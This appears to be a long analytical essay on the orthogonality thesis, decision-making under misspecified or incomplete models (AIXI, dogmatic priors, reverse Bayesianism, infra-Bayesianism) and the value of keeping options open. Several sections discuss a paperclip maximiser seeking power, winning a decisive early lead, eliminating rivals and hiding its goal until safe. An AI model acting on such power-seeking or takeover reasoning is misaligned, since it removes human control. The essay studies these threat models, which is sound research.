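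Suppose the warehouse robot's objective is to deliver as many "goods" as possible, and it learns that some sealed boxes are empty. It has to decide whether an empty box still counts. One could say that the robot has learned a fact about boxes or that its objective has changed, and nothing in the original program settles which description is correct. The robot won't necessarily lose to a rival, because a change in values might make it better at surviving, worse or no different. Obliqueness by itself therefore gives broad goals no advantage.

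In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), a blogger named beren objects to the orthogonality thesis because of the computation that flexible goals require. In the most flexible kind of agent, the world model, planner and objective are separate, so a designer can replace the objective without changing the other two. But planning every action from scratch takes an enormous amount of computation, so developers often train a system to act directly on what has earned reward before. Such a system is fast, but it is tied to that reward and may learn nothing about features of the world that didn't affect its score. In the LessWrong version, beren clarifies that the objection is to the idea of one system that can switch between arbitrary goals while running, which is separate from whether someone could build a system for any chosen goal.

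This argument supports the objection to narrow systems in one respect, since a robot trained on dry floors would know little about floods. Richens, Everitt and Abel prove a related result in *General agents need world models* (2025). Any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings, and more complex goals require a more accurate model.

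However, the result concerns the variety of goals an agent can reach, and these may all serve a single final goal. A paperclip maximiser that had to run mines, ships and law firms would have many different subgoals. The argument about resources can also favour specialists, because if generality takes a lot of resources, a specialist will beat a generalist wherever the task stays the same. beren leaves open whether the future will contain one general system, several, or a very large number of specialists.

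### Knowledge and resources as instrumental goals

The standard reply to the selection argument is that a narrow goal can give a system nearly all the motives that a broad one would. According to Arbital, a paperclip maximiser would "do science research (for now)" whenever this would produce more paperclips later. Anyone who expects it to make fewer paperclips because it lacks the curiosity to study electromagnetism is claiming to know a better strategy, which a sufficiently intelligent maximiser would also know.

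In the discussion of *Self reference breaks the orthogonality thesis*, another critic suggests that an agent inside the world it models really has two objectives, to improve the world and to improve its model of the world. The same reply applies here. The maximiser improves its model because a more accurate model lets it make more paperclips, and it stops when greater accuracy would no longer increase the number it makes.

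The reply is less complete when nobody can foresee what a piece of knowledge will be good for. The maximiser could still notice that aimless research has often proved useful, and set aside a tenth of its computing power for it. The amount would depend on its estimate of the benefits. If it greatly underestimated them, an agent that valued knowledge for its own sake would do more research and might overtake it. But that agent would also continue when further research was a waste. To show that broad curiosity gives a competitive advantage, the critic must show that narrow agents persistently undervalue knowledge, and by so much that they lose more than the curious agent wastes. The selection argument gives no reason to expect this.

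Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of this idea don't establish it strongly enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. The reply to Land needs only a much weaker claim, that a maximiser will pursue knowledge and resources when they would help it make paperclips. But if Thorstad is right, Land's argument has a problem, because it assumes that every advanced mind will end up pursuing the same few useful means.

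### How large a handicap would matter

Even if a narrow goal makes an agent somewhat less efficient, the agent might still win. In the discussion on Arbital, Yudkowsky asked whether a paperclip maximiser that could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent would satisfy the thesis. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had assumed that it would not, but he estimated that such a gap would make little difference in a single race. He imagined two projects whose productivity varied randomly, typically by a factor of two, with the more productive one taking over the world. A project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time.

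One can extend his calculation to a longer race, in which luck averages out over $n$ independent periods. A project with handicap $h$ then wins with probability

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\ln(1-h)}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

| Handicap | Number of periods | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 48% |
| 5% | 100 | 30% |
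| 5% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 90% | 1 | 1% |

The selection argument therefore works only if the handicap is very large or the contest is long. Christiano noted that more competitors would also make a small handicap matter more.

The handicap would also have to affect narrow goals specifically. Christiano thought that if there was a goal an efficient agent couldn't have, it was much more likely to be human values than paperclips. He suggested systems with more complex goals might have to do slightly more work to pursue them, in which case breadth would be the handicap. But he was unsure about all of this, and his main complaint was that other people in the discussion were too confident.

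### Preparing for ever

*Alignment is not intelligent*, another LessWrong post, goes further than Land's claim about competition. It argues that an intelligent agent can't be certain its final goal will stay the same, so it should prepare for every goal it might come to have, which mostly means gaining power. A commenter replied that an agent has no reason to serve a goal it doesn't yet have. A paperclip maximiser that knew it would start wanting stamps at midnight would make as many paperclips as it could before then, and might destroy itself to protect them.

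The author answered with an agent that wants cups but knows it will start wanting paperclips on New Year's Eve. Its only action is to start a paperclip factory, which takes six hours to begin production. The author thought the agent should obviously plan ahead, while the commenter thought it wouldn't care when the factory started, because every starting time gives the same number of cups. The commenter is right about a pure optimiser. An agent that cared about satisfying its future goals would plan ahead, but that concern would already be part of its present objective.

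A more general objection is that an agent that prepares forever never achieves anything. A paperclip maximiser that spends all its time gaining power makes no paperclips and scores zero. Even a plan to make one paperclip and then guard it would score higher, if it had some chance of working.

How long to prepare depends on growth and risk. Suppose the maximiser builds up its factories until time $T$ and then makes paperclips at a steady rate $K(T)$ until something destroys it. If the risk of destruction is $r$ per year throughout, its expected output is

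$$V(T) = \frac{K(T)\,e^{-rT}}{r}$$

The maximiser should keep building capacity as long as that capacity grows faster than the risk $r$. With growth of 8% a year and a risk of 2%, it should keep building, but once growth falls below 2% it should start making paperclips. If growth never slowed, every delay would look worthwhile, and a pure optimiser following its own calculations would never start. In practice, growth has to slow when matter and energy run short.

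This objection defeats the idea that every intelligent agent should only gather power, but not the selection argument, because selection depends on which agents survive, whatever they achieve by their own standards. Suppose two rivals start at the same size. One grows by 8% a year, while the other spends some of its resources on paperclips and grows by 6%. After a century, the first is about six and a half times as large as the second and may be able to eliminate it.

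A maximiser that foresaw this would put off making paperclips until it was safe. Until then it would behave just like an agent that valued power for its own sake, so competition couldn't remove its goal. If the danger never passed, the maximiser would survive with its goal intact but never make a paperclip. Anyone who argues that competition would remove such goals has to show that maximisers can't wait, or that keeping an unused goal puts them at a disadvantage.

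### Ants

An agent can succeed without general intelligence. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* pointed out that ants do extremely well because they suit their particular surroundings, even though evolution improves them slowly. Simple AI agents could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from their competitors. Huge numbers of them might beat a few very intelligent agents by being fast and varied.

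lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with people to rule the future, and that if they were, people could change their environment faster than they could adapt. The first point narrows the claim considerably. General intelligence would no longer be an advantage in complex environments as such, only in a contest for control over everything. The second point may be true of ants, but bacteria are a harder case. People have changed their environment with antibiotics, and resistant strains have spread without any understanding of the drugs.

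The outcome depends on the kind of change. Large numbers and rapid variation help when some variants can already cope with the new conditions. Intelligence helps when none can, or when there is time for only one attempt. Anyone claiming that general capability wins would have to show that contests between AI systems mostly involve situations where intelligence helps. Even this would not show that a narrow goal is a disadvantage, because an intelligent agent could have one. It would only show an advantage of intelligence over simplicity.

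### Winning only once

A narrow agent that gained a decisive early lead could eliminate its rivals and then make paperclips unopposed, so it might not have to outlast them in a long contest. lumpenspace calls this possibility the strongest objection to the selection argument. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* adds that it wouldn't require a sudden leap in intelligence. In a society that had already handed most of its work to AI, the first system with roughly general intelligence might take over the rest.

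lumpenspace replies that the winner would still need a great deal of intelligence. It would have to repair itself, control its descendants and guard against threats it couldn't fully model. This is true, but an agent can use intelligence for all of these tasks without valuing it for its own sake. lumpenspace also finds it contradictory that an agent could be clever enough to defeat everyone and never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But it might notice and not mind. People who learn that evolution gave them a taste for sugar don't usually stop liking cake.

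With no rivals left, competition could continue only inside the winner. Christiano described how a powerful agent could contain many processes, some of them better at spreading themselves than at serving its overall goal, and might need constant effort to suppress them. A paperclip maximiser that relaxed this effort could gradually turn into something else. The selection argument would still hold only if such processes spread faster than the maximiser could find and remove them, and did so before it had used up most of the resources within reach, since a later change of goal would not matter.

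## What an optimiser does when reality lies outside its model

Even a paperclip maximiser with no rivals left could lose everything to an event that its world model doesn't contain. The four views differ most over such events. If the truth is among the possibilities a pure optimiser considers, it can usually learn the truth from experience and act on it. Otherwise, the expected-utility formula still gives a best action, but that action may be bad.

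### Small worlds and large ones

The statistician Leonard Savage, who published the standard axioms for choice under subjective probabilities in 1954, compared two proverbs. "Look before you leap" is advice to think through every possible event and decide in advance what to do in each case, while "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" is advice to wait. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, Binmore (2007) uses the proverbs to define a *small world* as one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap, and a *large world* as one in which you can't cross some bridges before you come to them.

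Savage's example of a small world is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has one egg left. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away, and the egg is either good or rotten, so there are only six combinations to compare. Savage thought even a picnic or a game of chess was too large to plan this way. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer of tin cans, who can safely claim that no other design uses less tin, with a manufacturer designing an aircraft's flight controls, for which there may be no best design.

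Binmore (2017) argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage meant his theory only for small worlds and that later economists were wrong to apply it everywhere. Savage was slightly less strict than this suggests. He called it "utterly ridiculous" to plan one's whole life in advance, but he thought people deal with large problems by marking off a small world and applying the theory inside it. Choosing the small world was a matter of judgement and experience, and he could give no complete rules for it. A pure optimiser can't use the expected-utility formula to make this choice.

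### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Suppose an agent assumes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 60% of the time, and initially gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. The coin actually lands heads 45% of the time. Statisticians call a model like this *misspecified* because none of its hypotheses is true.

A head is three times as likely under the 60% hypothesis as under the 20% one, and a tail is half as likely. After 100 tosses with the typical result of 45 heads and 55 tails, the odds in favour of 60% are

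$$\frac{3^{45}}{2^{55}} \approx 82{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

The agent is now almost certain of something false, although it has followed conditionalisation perfectly. This happens because the rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and 60% fits the tosses less badly than 20%.

Someone then offers the agent even-money bets on heads. It values each bet at 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 per unit staked and accepts, but the bets lose 0.1 per unit on average, since 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. The evidence has made the agent's decisions worse, because it would have refused these bets before the first toss. Its overall probability of heads was then 0.4, which made a bet on heads worth −0.2 per unit.

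More evidence doesn't help. After 1,000 tosses, the odds in favour of 60% are typically about $10^{49}$ to 1. If the agent's objective is the logarithm of its wealth, it will calculate that its best plan is to stake a fifth of its money on every toss. Over the next 100 tosses, it will typically lose 98% of its money and become even more confident in 60%. Optimising increases the loss because the agent bets most heavily where its model is too optimistic.

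A person watching might notice that 45 heads is too few, because a coin that landed heads 60% of the time would produce 45 or fewer in only about 0.2% of runs of 100 tosses. An agent with a fixed objective could run the same test, but conditionalisation doesn't include it. The test would also show only that the list of hypotheses was inadequate, and the agent would still have to work out what to add.

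Binmore reads Savage as offering a remedy for this. Before settling on a *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, an agent should ask what it would believe after each possible course of events and adjust its answers until they are consistent. An agent that asked what it would believe after 45 heads in 100 tosses would probably suspect a bias between 20% and 60%, and would add a bias in that range to its list. But a large world has far too many possible courses of events to check. As Binmore says, nobody would argue that Newton should have considered that a photon might be in two places at once.

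Carissimo and Korecki (2023) point out in *Limits of Optimization* that a workable model of an open system, such as an economy, has to leave out many outside influences. These have no effect on the optimisation, however important they are in reality, and extra computing power doesn't change that.

### AIXI and the attempt to leave nothing out

If the trouble is a missing hypothesis, one remedy is to include every hypothesis. AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, comes close to doing this. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and makes its predictions from their weighted sum,

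$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu$$

where $\nu$ is an environment and $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's initial weight, so simple environments start with an advantage. These weights are one example of a universal prior.

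AIXI would not make the coin agent's mistake. Suppose the program for a 45% coin is 20 bits longer than the program for a 60% coin, which makes it about a million times less probable at the start. Every 100 typical tosses of a 45% coin improve the longer program's odds by a factor of about 96. The two programs are about equally probable after roughly 300 tosses, and after 500 the longer one is about 8,000 times more probable. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a similar guarantee for predicting any sequence of zeros and ones that a program can generate. The total number of wrong predictions never exceeds a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program.

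However, nobody can build AIXI. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no algorithm can find the shortest program for every environment.

AIXI is also missing from its own hypotheses. It considers only environments that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI. It therefore can't fully represent a world that contains a second AIXI, or one that contains the machine doing its own calculations. It can assign some probability to its observations ending, which one can interpret as its death, but it treats its own reasoning as happening outside the world. A computable approximation has a similar problem, because an agent that runs a large number of candidate programs needs more computation than any one of them.

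### A prior that prevents learning

Leike and Hutter found a further problem, which arises even when the truth is among AIXI's hypotheses. They start with any fixed policy that a program can carry out, such as always taking the central aisle of a warehouse. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives no further reward once it deviates. They call this outcome "hell" and give the environment a large share of the prior. An agent that follows the policy sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so it never gets evidence against hell.

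Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be any small positive number. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the hell environment keeps a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for as long as the agent obeys, and the ordinary universal prior keeps the remaining $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. A deviation earns nothing in hell and at most 1 elsewhere, so

$$\text{value of deviating} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

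The agent will follow the policy whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent assigns hell a probability of about 91% and expects at most 0.09 from deviating. A robot that expects 0.2 from the central aisle will stay in it, even if the outer aisle would in fact bring 1.

Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*. Unlike the coin agent, which failed because it lacked the true hypothesis, the dogmatic agent has it but avoids the actions that would confirm it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another bad prior for AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length. This prior stops the agent from acting at all.

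Leike and Hutter say that the choices behind these priors would be "unlucky or adversarial". But it is hard to say which priors are safe, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to pick out a natural one. They mention extra exploration as a remedy. This would get the robot out of the central aisle, but the robot would sometimes have to act against its own calculations, and if hell were real, one experiment would ruin the robot.

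### A hypothesis for everything else

A more modest remedy is to keep a short list of hypotheses and add a *catch-all*, a hypothesis that covers everything not on the list. The coin agent could set aside 1% of its prior for "some other bias", with all values from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 100 typical tosses this hypothesis would have a probability of about 19%, and after 200 about 94%, by which point the agent would refuse to bet on heads.

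This catch-all works because it makes definite predictions, but it would still miss a coin that always alternated between heads and tails. A catch-all that covered everything would assign no particular probability to any result, so no result could count for or against it.

A catch-all also needs a score. The warehouse robot's expected scores were −67 for the central aisle and −70 for the outer one. If it gives unknown disasters a probability of 1% and a score of −1,000, these fall to −76.3 and −79.3, and it still takes the central aisle. If it instead gives them a probability of 2% in the central aisle and 1% in the outer one, the central aisle's score falls to −85.7, and the robot takes the outer aisle. So a catch-all of this kind changes the robot's choice only if surprises are more likely, or worse, with some actions than with others, which means the robot needs some information about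 events it can't describe.

### Adding new possibilities to old beliefs

After a flood, the robot has to fit water into its existing beliefs. Conditionalisation can't do this, because it rules possibilities out and never adds any. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that when an agent discovers new possibilities, it should give them probability taken from all the old ones, keeping the ratios between the old ones the same.

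Karni and Vierø define a state of the world by what each available action would lead to. A robot with two aisles and two possible consequences, "on time" and "late", has $2^2 = 4$ states. If it discovers a third consequence, "damaged", it has $3^2 = 9$. If it discovers a third route instead, it has $2^3 = 8$, because each old state splits in two. Suppose the original four states had probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, and the robot gives the five states involving damage a total probability of 10%. The old probabilities shrink in proportion to 0.81, 0.045, 0.036 and 0.009, so the state in which both aisles lead to "on time" is still 18 times as likely as the next most likely of the original states.

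The rule also applies to possibilities that the agent had thought of but given a probability of zero, which conditionalisation can never raise. Karni and Vierø illustrate this with the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease, but had not considered that the bowls could spread it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states as well.

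Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, expects the rule to be useful but identifies two weaknesses. The rule doesn't determine the new probabilities, so the robot could just as well have assigned damage a probability of 60%. It also preserves the old ratios even though the agent has just learned that they came from an incomplete picture of the world.

Schipper shows that even slight doubt about a prior can lead an agent to abandon it after discovering a new possibility. Suppose an agent always acts on the prior it trusts most. It has 99% confidence in an "even" prior, which makes rain and no rain equally likely, and 1% in a "wet" prior, which makes rain twice as likely as no rain, so it acts on the even one. It then discovers a new possibility, and there are 100 ways to extend the even prior to include it, each with a confidence of 0.99%. If the agent considers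 only one extension of the wet prior, that extension keeps the full 1%, so the agent switches to it, even though every extension obeyed the rule. This result depends on the agent picking one prior. If it averaged them all, the probability of rain would stay at about 50%.

Whether to keep the old ratios depends on where they came from. Suppose the robot gives a blocked aisle a probability of 5%, then learns that water pipes can burst. If 5% was the proportion of past journeys on which anything had blocked the aisle, the figure already includes leaks and can stay. If the robot got 5% by adding up the chances of pallets, boxes and people blocking the aisle, it left out a cause, and the figure should rise. The rule keeps the figure at 5% in both cases.

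### Expecting to be surprised

An agent might also prepare for discoveries. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson accept that becoming aware of a new possibility can change a person's beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways, but they argue that people can still anticipate such discoveries. People can't predict which new possibility they will think of, but they can learn which situations tend to produce surprises.

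Steele and Stefánsson base an example on a 1920s Australian decision about the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. A conservationist can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or keep digging it up by hand. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but doesn't think of the possibility that it will also eat native plants. In reality, the moth eradicated the cactus, but some similar introductions ended badly. A conservationist today could therefore expect more surprises from releasing an insect than from digging, even if she couldn't say what they would be.

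The robot's catch-all did not include this knowledge. If the robot has had three unexplained stoppages in 1,000 trips through the old building and six in 100 trips through a new wing, it has a reason to avoid the new wing when it can. But such a record helps predict only surprises that are about as frequent and as severe as earlier ones. It can't include a disaster that would have destroyed both the robot and the record.

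Karni and Vierø (2016) formalise this kind of anticipation. In their model, an agent has beliefs about how likely it is to discover unknown consequences, and it assigns a utility to consequences it can't imagine and that may not exist. They derive both from the agent's choices. This suits an economist studying people, who already make such choices, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to decide what numbers the robot should start with.

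### Planning for the worst environment in a set

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, drops the requirement that some hypothesis describe the world completely. A hypothesis is instead a set of environments that share certain features and may differ in everything else. For a single set $C$, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best guaranteed result:

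$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in C}\; E^{\pi}_{\mu}[U]$$

Here $E^{\pi}_{\mu}[U]$ is the expected utility of following $\pi$ in environment $\mu$.

Suppose an agent assumes only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 40% and 60%. At worst, an even-money bet on either heads or tails loses 0.2 per unit on average, so the agent refuses both. If it can narrow the range to between 42% and 48%, a bet on tails gains at least 0.04 per unit on average, and it accepts. It doesn't need a separate hypothesis for 45%. The guarantee would still hold if the chance varied from toss to toss by a rule too complicated for the agent to compute, as long as the chance stayed within the range. This is useful for an agent much smaller than the world around it.

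Economists already had a similar rule for choices where the probabilities are unclear. Binmore discusses an urn with 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is between 0 and 2/3, and the worst-case rule evaluates a bet on white as if that probability were 0. Binmore doubts that an agent that has just met something new will have anything as orderly as a set of probability distributions. He proposes that it keep its old probabilities for familiar events, work out a lower and an upper probability for each new one, and use a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, the probability of white would be 1/3. This method is less pessimistic than the worst-case rule, but it gives no guarantee.

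The infra-Bayesian guarantee also depends on the real environment belonging to the set. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the agent that assumed a range of 42% to 48% loses on average 0.1 per unit it bets on tails. A wider set gives more protection but can leave the agent with no basis for choosing. If a robot's set includes an environment in which every action leads to the same disaster, every policy has the same worst case and the rule can't rank them. Somebody still has to decide how wide to make the set, which is the judgement that Savage could not reduce to rules.

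### Scores for new outcomes

None of these remedies requires the agent to give up its final objective. A catch-all adds a hypothesis and a score for it. Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how an agent ranks gambles over outcomes it already knew about, and in their theorem the old scores carry over unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson take the agent's ends as given. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps its scores but judges a policy by its worst expected score, so it is a pure optimiser but doesn't maximise ordinary expected utility. Extra exploration doesn't change the objective either, though an agent that sometimes ignores its calculations is no longer a pure optimiser.

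Some evidence supports Karni and Vierø's assumption as a description of people. Schipper reports that he and a colleague tested it in experiments and could not reject it. But their participants only learned of additional outcomes in lotteries, which is very different from an experience that changes what a person cares about.

Keeping the old scores doesn't provide a score for something new. If a delivery robot's objective is a table with one score for "on time" and another for "late", then "damaged" has no score, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't supply one. A formula avoids this gap. A robot whose objective is minus the delivery time can score a flood as soon as it can predict the delay. But the formula may produce a score that nobody wants, because the robot will drive through the water if that is the quickest way, even if it splashes a live cable beside someone's feet.

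Whoever extends the table has to decide how bad damage is compared with lateness, and the old scores may not settle this. Critics of fixed objectives have a better case here than they do about planning or learning, because responding to a new situation can include deciding what matters in it. A defender could reply that the designers should write a broader objective from the start, but the designers would then have to know what they wanted in situations they had never considered.

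## What keeping options open is worth

An agent that can't predict what will happen, or what will matter when it does, can still avoid committing to a single course of action. lumpenspace argued that selection favours agents that value open options for their own sake. A pure optimiser already has a reason to keep options open, because they have value under ordinary expected utility. How much value they have depends on what the agent's model contains.

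### Flexibility within expected utility

Suppose a warehouse can buy its robot one of two grippers. The specialised gripper scores 100 in state A, where all goods arrive in standard boxes, and 0 in state B, where they don't. The flexible gripper scores 92 in A and 80 in B. If $p$ is the probability of B, the flexible gripper has the higher expected utility when

$$92(1-p) + 80p > 100(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{11}$$

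At a probability of 10%, just above this threshold, the flexible gripper is worth 90.8 and the specialised one 90. An agent whose model omits B compares 92 with 100 and never buys the flexible gripper, however carefully it calculates. It would choose better, even without knowing what B was, if its model included a catch-all such as "something makes the specialised gripper useless" with a probability above 1/11 and roughly the right scores.

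The flexible gripper protects against B but leaves nothing to decide later. A robot that carried both grippers could pick one after seeing the goods. With the same 10% chance of B, its expected value would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98. This is 7.2 more than with the better gripper alone, so the robot should carry both if doing so lowers that value by less than 7.2.

More generally, if $U(b,s)$ is the score of item $b$ in state $s$, then

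$$\sum_s p(s)\,\max_b U(b,s) \;\ge\; \max_b \sum_s p(s)\,U(b,s)$$

The left side is the value of choosing after learning the state, and the right side is the value of choosing before. The left side can't be smaller, because in each state the agent can at least pick the item it would have chosen in advance. The difference is the option value, which is zero if one item is best in every state or if the agent will learn nothing before it has to choose.

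### Decisions that cannot be undone

Economists worked out much of this theory for decisions about wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that the chance to learn more strengthens the case for delaying irreversible development.

Suppose a dam will turn out to be worth either +100 or −80, with equal probability, and leaving the valley alone is worth 0. Building now is worth 10 on average, so a planner who compares only "build now" with "never build" will build. If the planner can pay 5 to learn the result first, they will build only if it is good, and the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 45. The information would be worth buying at any price below 40.

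The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn are all present. If the worse result were +20 instead of −80, the planner would build either way and the study would be a waste of money. If the planner could remove a bad dam and restore the valley for a total loss of 10, building at once would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, the same value as paying for the study first.

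A large option value doesn't always make waiting the best choice. Suppose free information will arrive next year, but building this year produces electricity worth an extra 45. Waiting is worth 50, of which 40 comes from being able to use the information. Building now is worth 55, so the planner should build, and the information has no value because it doesn't affect the decision. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value and the value of information can differ like this, although one sets a bound on the other.

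The original argument also assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". But an agent often learns only by acting. If the planner could build a tenth of the dam, gain 10 or lose 8, and finish it only if the result was good, the plan would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 8 = 46. This is slightly better than the study, even though the plan begins with an irreversible step. Similarly, a robot can't discover whether a new floor is slippery by standing still, but it can drive slowly at first.

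The case for delay is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. When the planner can build a dam of any size, the argument needs further conditions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### Menus and unnamed contingencies

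In all these examples the agent could list the states. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, instead started from a person's preference for flexibility and derived the possibilities that would explain it. In his model, a person chooses a menu now and one item from it later.

Imagine choosing the menu for a dinner several months away. Someone who knows they will want fish gains nothing from adding steak. Someone who strictly prefers a menu with both dishes to either dish alone must be unsure what they will want. Kreps assumed that a menu is never worse than a smaller menu contained in it. With some other mild conditions, he proved that the person chooses as if they gave each menu $x$ the score

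$$V(x) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{b \in x} U(b,s)$$

Each $s$ is a *subjective state*, one way the person's tastes might turn out, and $U(b,s)$ is the utility of dish $b$ in that state. The sum has no separate probabilities because they can be included in the utilities. If fish has a utility of 3 and steak 1 in one of two states, and the utilities are reversed in the other, a menu with either dish alone scores 4 and a menu with both scores 6.

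Kreps derived these states in his proof, without assuming that the person has them in mind, and later reinterpreted the theory as a model of unforeseen contingencies. Nehring (1999) likewise allows that a preference for flexibility may reflect a person's expectation that unforeseen contingencies will arise.

However, the same preferences can fit different sets of states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. With three dishes, either of these sets of utilities explains the preference:

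| Dish | First set: states 1, 2, 3 | Second set: states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dish 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Dish 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Dish 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

With the first set, a menu of one dish scores 4, any two dishes score 5 and all three score 6. With the second, the scores are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets rank the menus in the same order, although they differ in what the person might come to want.

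Dekel and colleagues solved this problem by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu contains dish 1 and a coin toss between dishes 2 and 3, and somebody adds a coin toss between dishes 1 and 2. The menu's score stays at 5 under the first set of utilities but rises from 4.5 to 5 under the second, because in state 2 the new lottery is better than anything already there. A person's choices between such menus can therefore show which set is correct. Dekel and colleagues prove that the possible later preferences are then essentially unique, provided each follows expected-utility theory and the person gains nothing from being able to randomise among the lotteries already on a menu.

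This theory covers some contingencies that an agent can't name. The warehouse robot can represent "a time when I would rather have the hook than the gripper" without having a variable for water. Dekel and colleagues describe this as replacing unforeseen external events with foreseen payoffs. They take no position on whether an agent that can do this still faces anything truly unforeseen.

But the agent still has to anticipate how much each item might matter. The theory represents the preferences an agent already has, not how much flexibility it ought to want. A robot whose model omitted state B would place no value on carrying a second gripper, and its choices would still satisfy Kreps's conditions. Someone could discover the omission only later, for instance by noticing that the robot often uses a hook when one happens to be there but never gives up anything to have one.

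### Counting the futures an agent can reach

Another way to measure open options is to ignore payoffs and measure how much control an agent has. Klyubin and colleagues introduced *empowerment* for this purpose in 2005. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) restates their definition as

$$\mathfrak{E}^n = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_{1:n};\,O_n)$$

$A_{1:n}$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $O_n$ is what the agent observes immediately afterwards. The mutual information $I$ measures in bits how much the actions reveal about the observation. The formula takes the maximum of $I$ over all ways of choosing the actions, which gives the *channel capacity*, the most information that can pass reliably through a channel. Here the channel is the world, which carries information from the agent's actions to its future sensors.

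If a robot at a junction can reach four distinguishable places, its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a dead end where no action changes anything, its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$. Unreliable actions lower empowerment. If a robot has two actions and each produces the other's result 10% of the time, its empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If wind blew the robot to a random place whatever it did, its empowerment would be zero, even though it might end up almost anywhere.

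Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a measure of possibility, not reward. A junction leading to four empty corners therefore has 2 bits of empowerment, while one leading to the packing station and the charger has only 1, although the second would be more useful to a delivery robot. According to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), channel capacity also takes so much computation that researchers often have to approximate it.

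Empowerment doesn't remove the problem of the unforeseen either. An agent calculates its empowerment from its own model of what its actions do, so an emergency exit missing from the model doesn't increase the agent's calculated empowerment.

### Why most objectives favour open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, propose a measure that does take goals into account. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward function $R$ assigns a score to each state. They define the *POWER* of a state $s$ as

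$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that the best policy can collect from $s$ onwards, where the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula averages over reward functions from a distribution $\mathcal D$, so POWER measures how well an agent at $s$ could pursue many different goals. The formula leaves out $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control being at $s$. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

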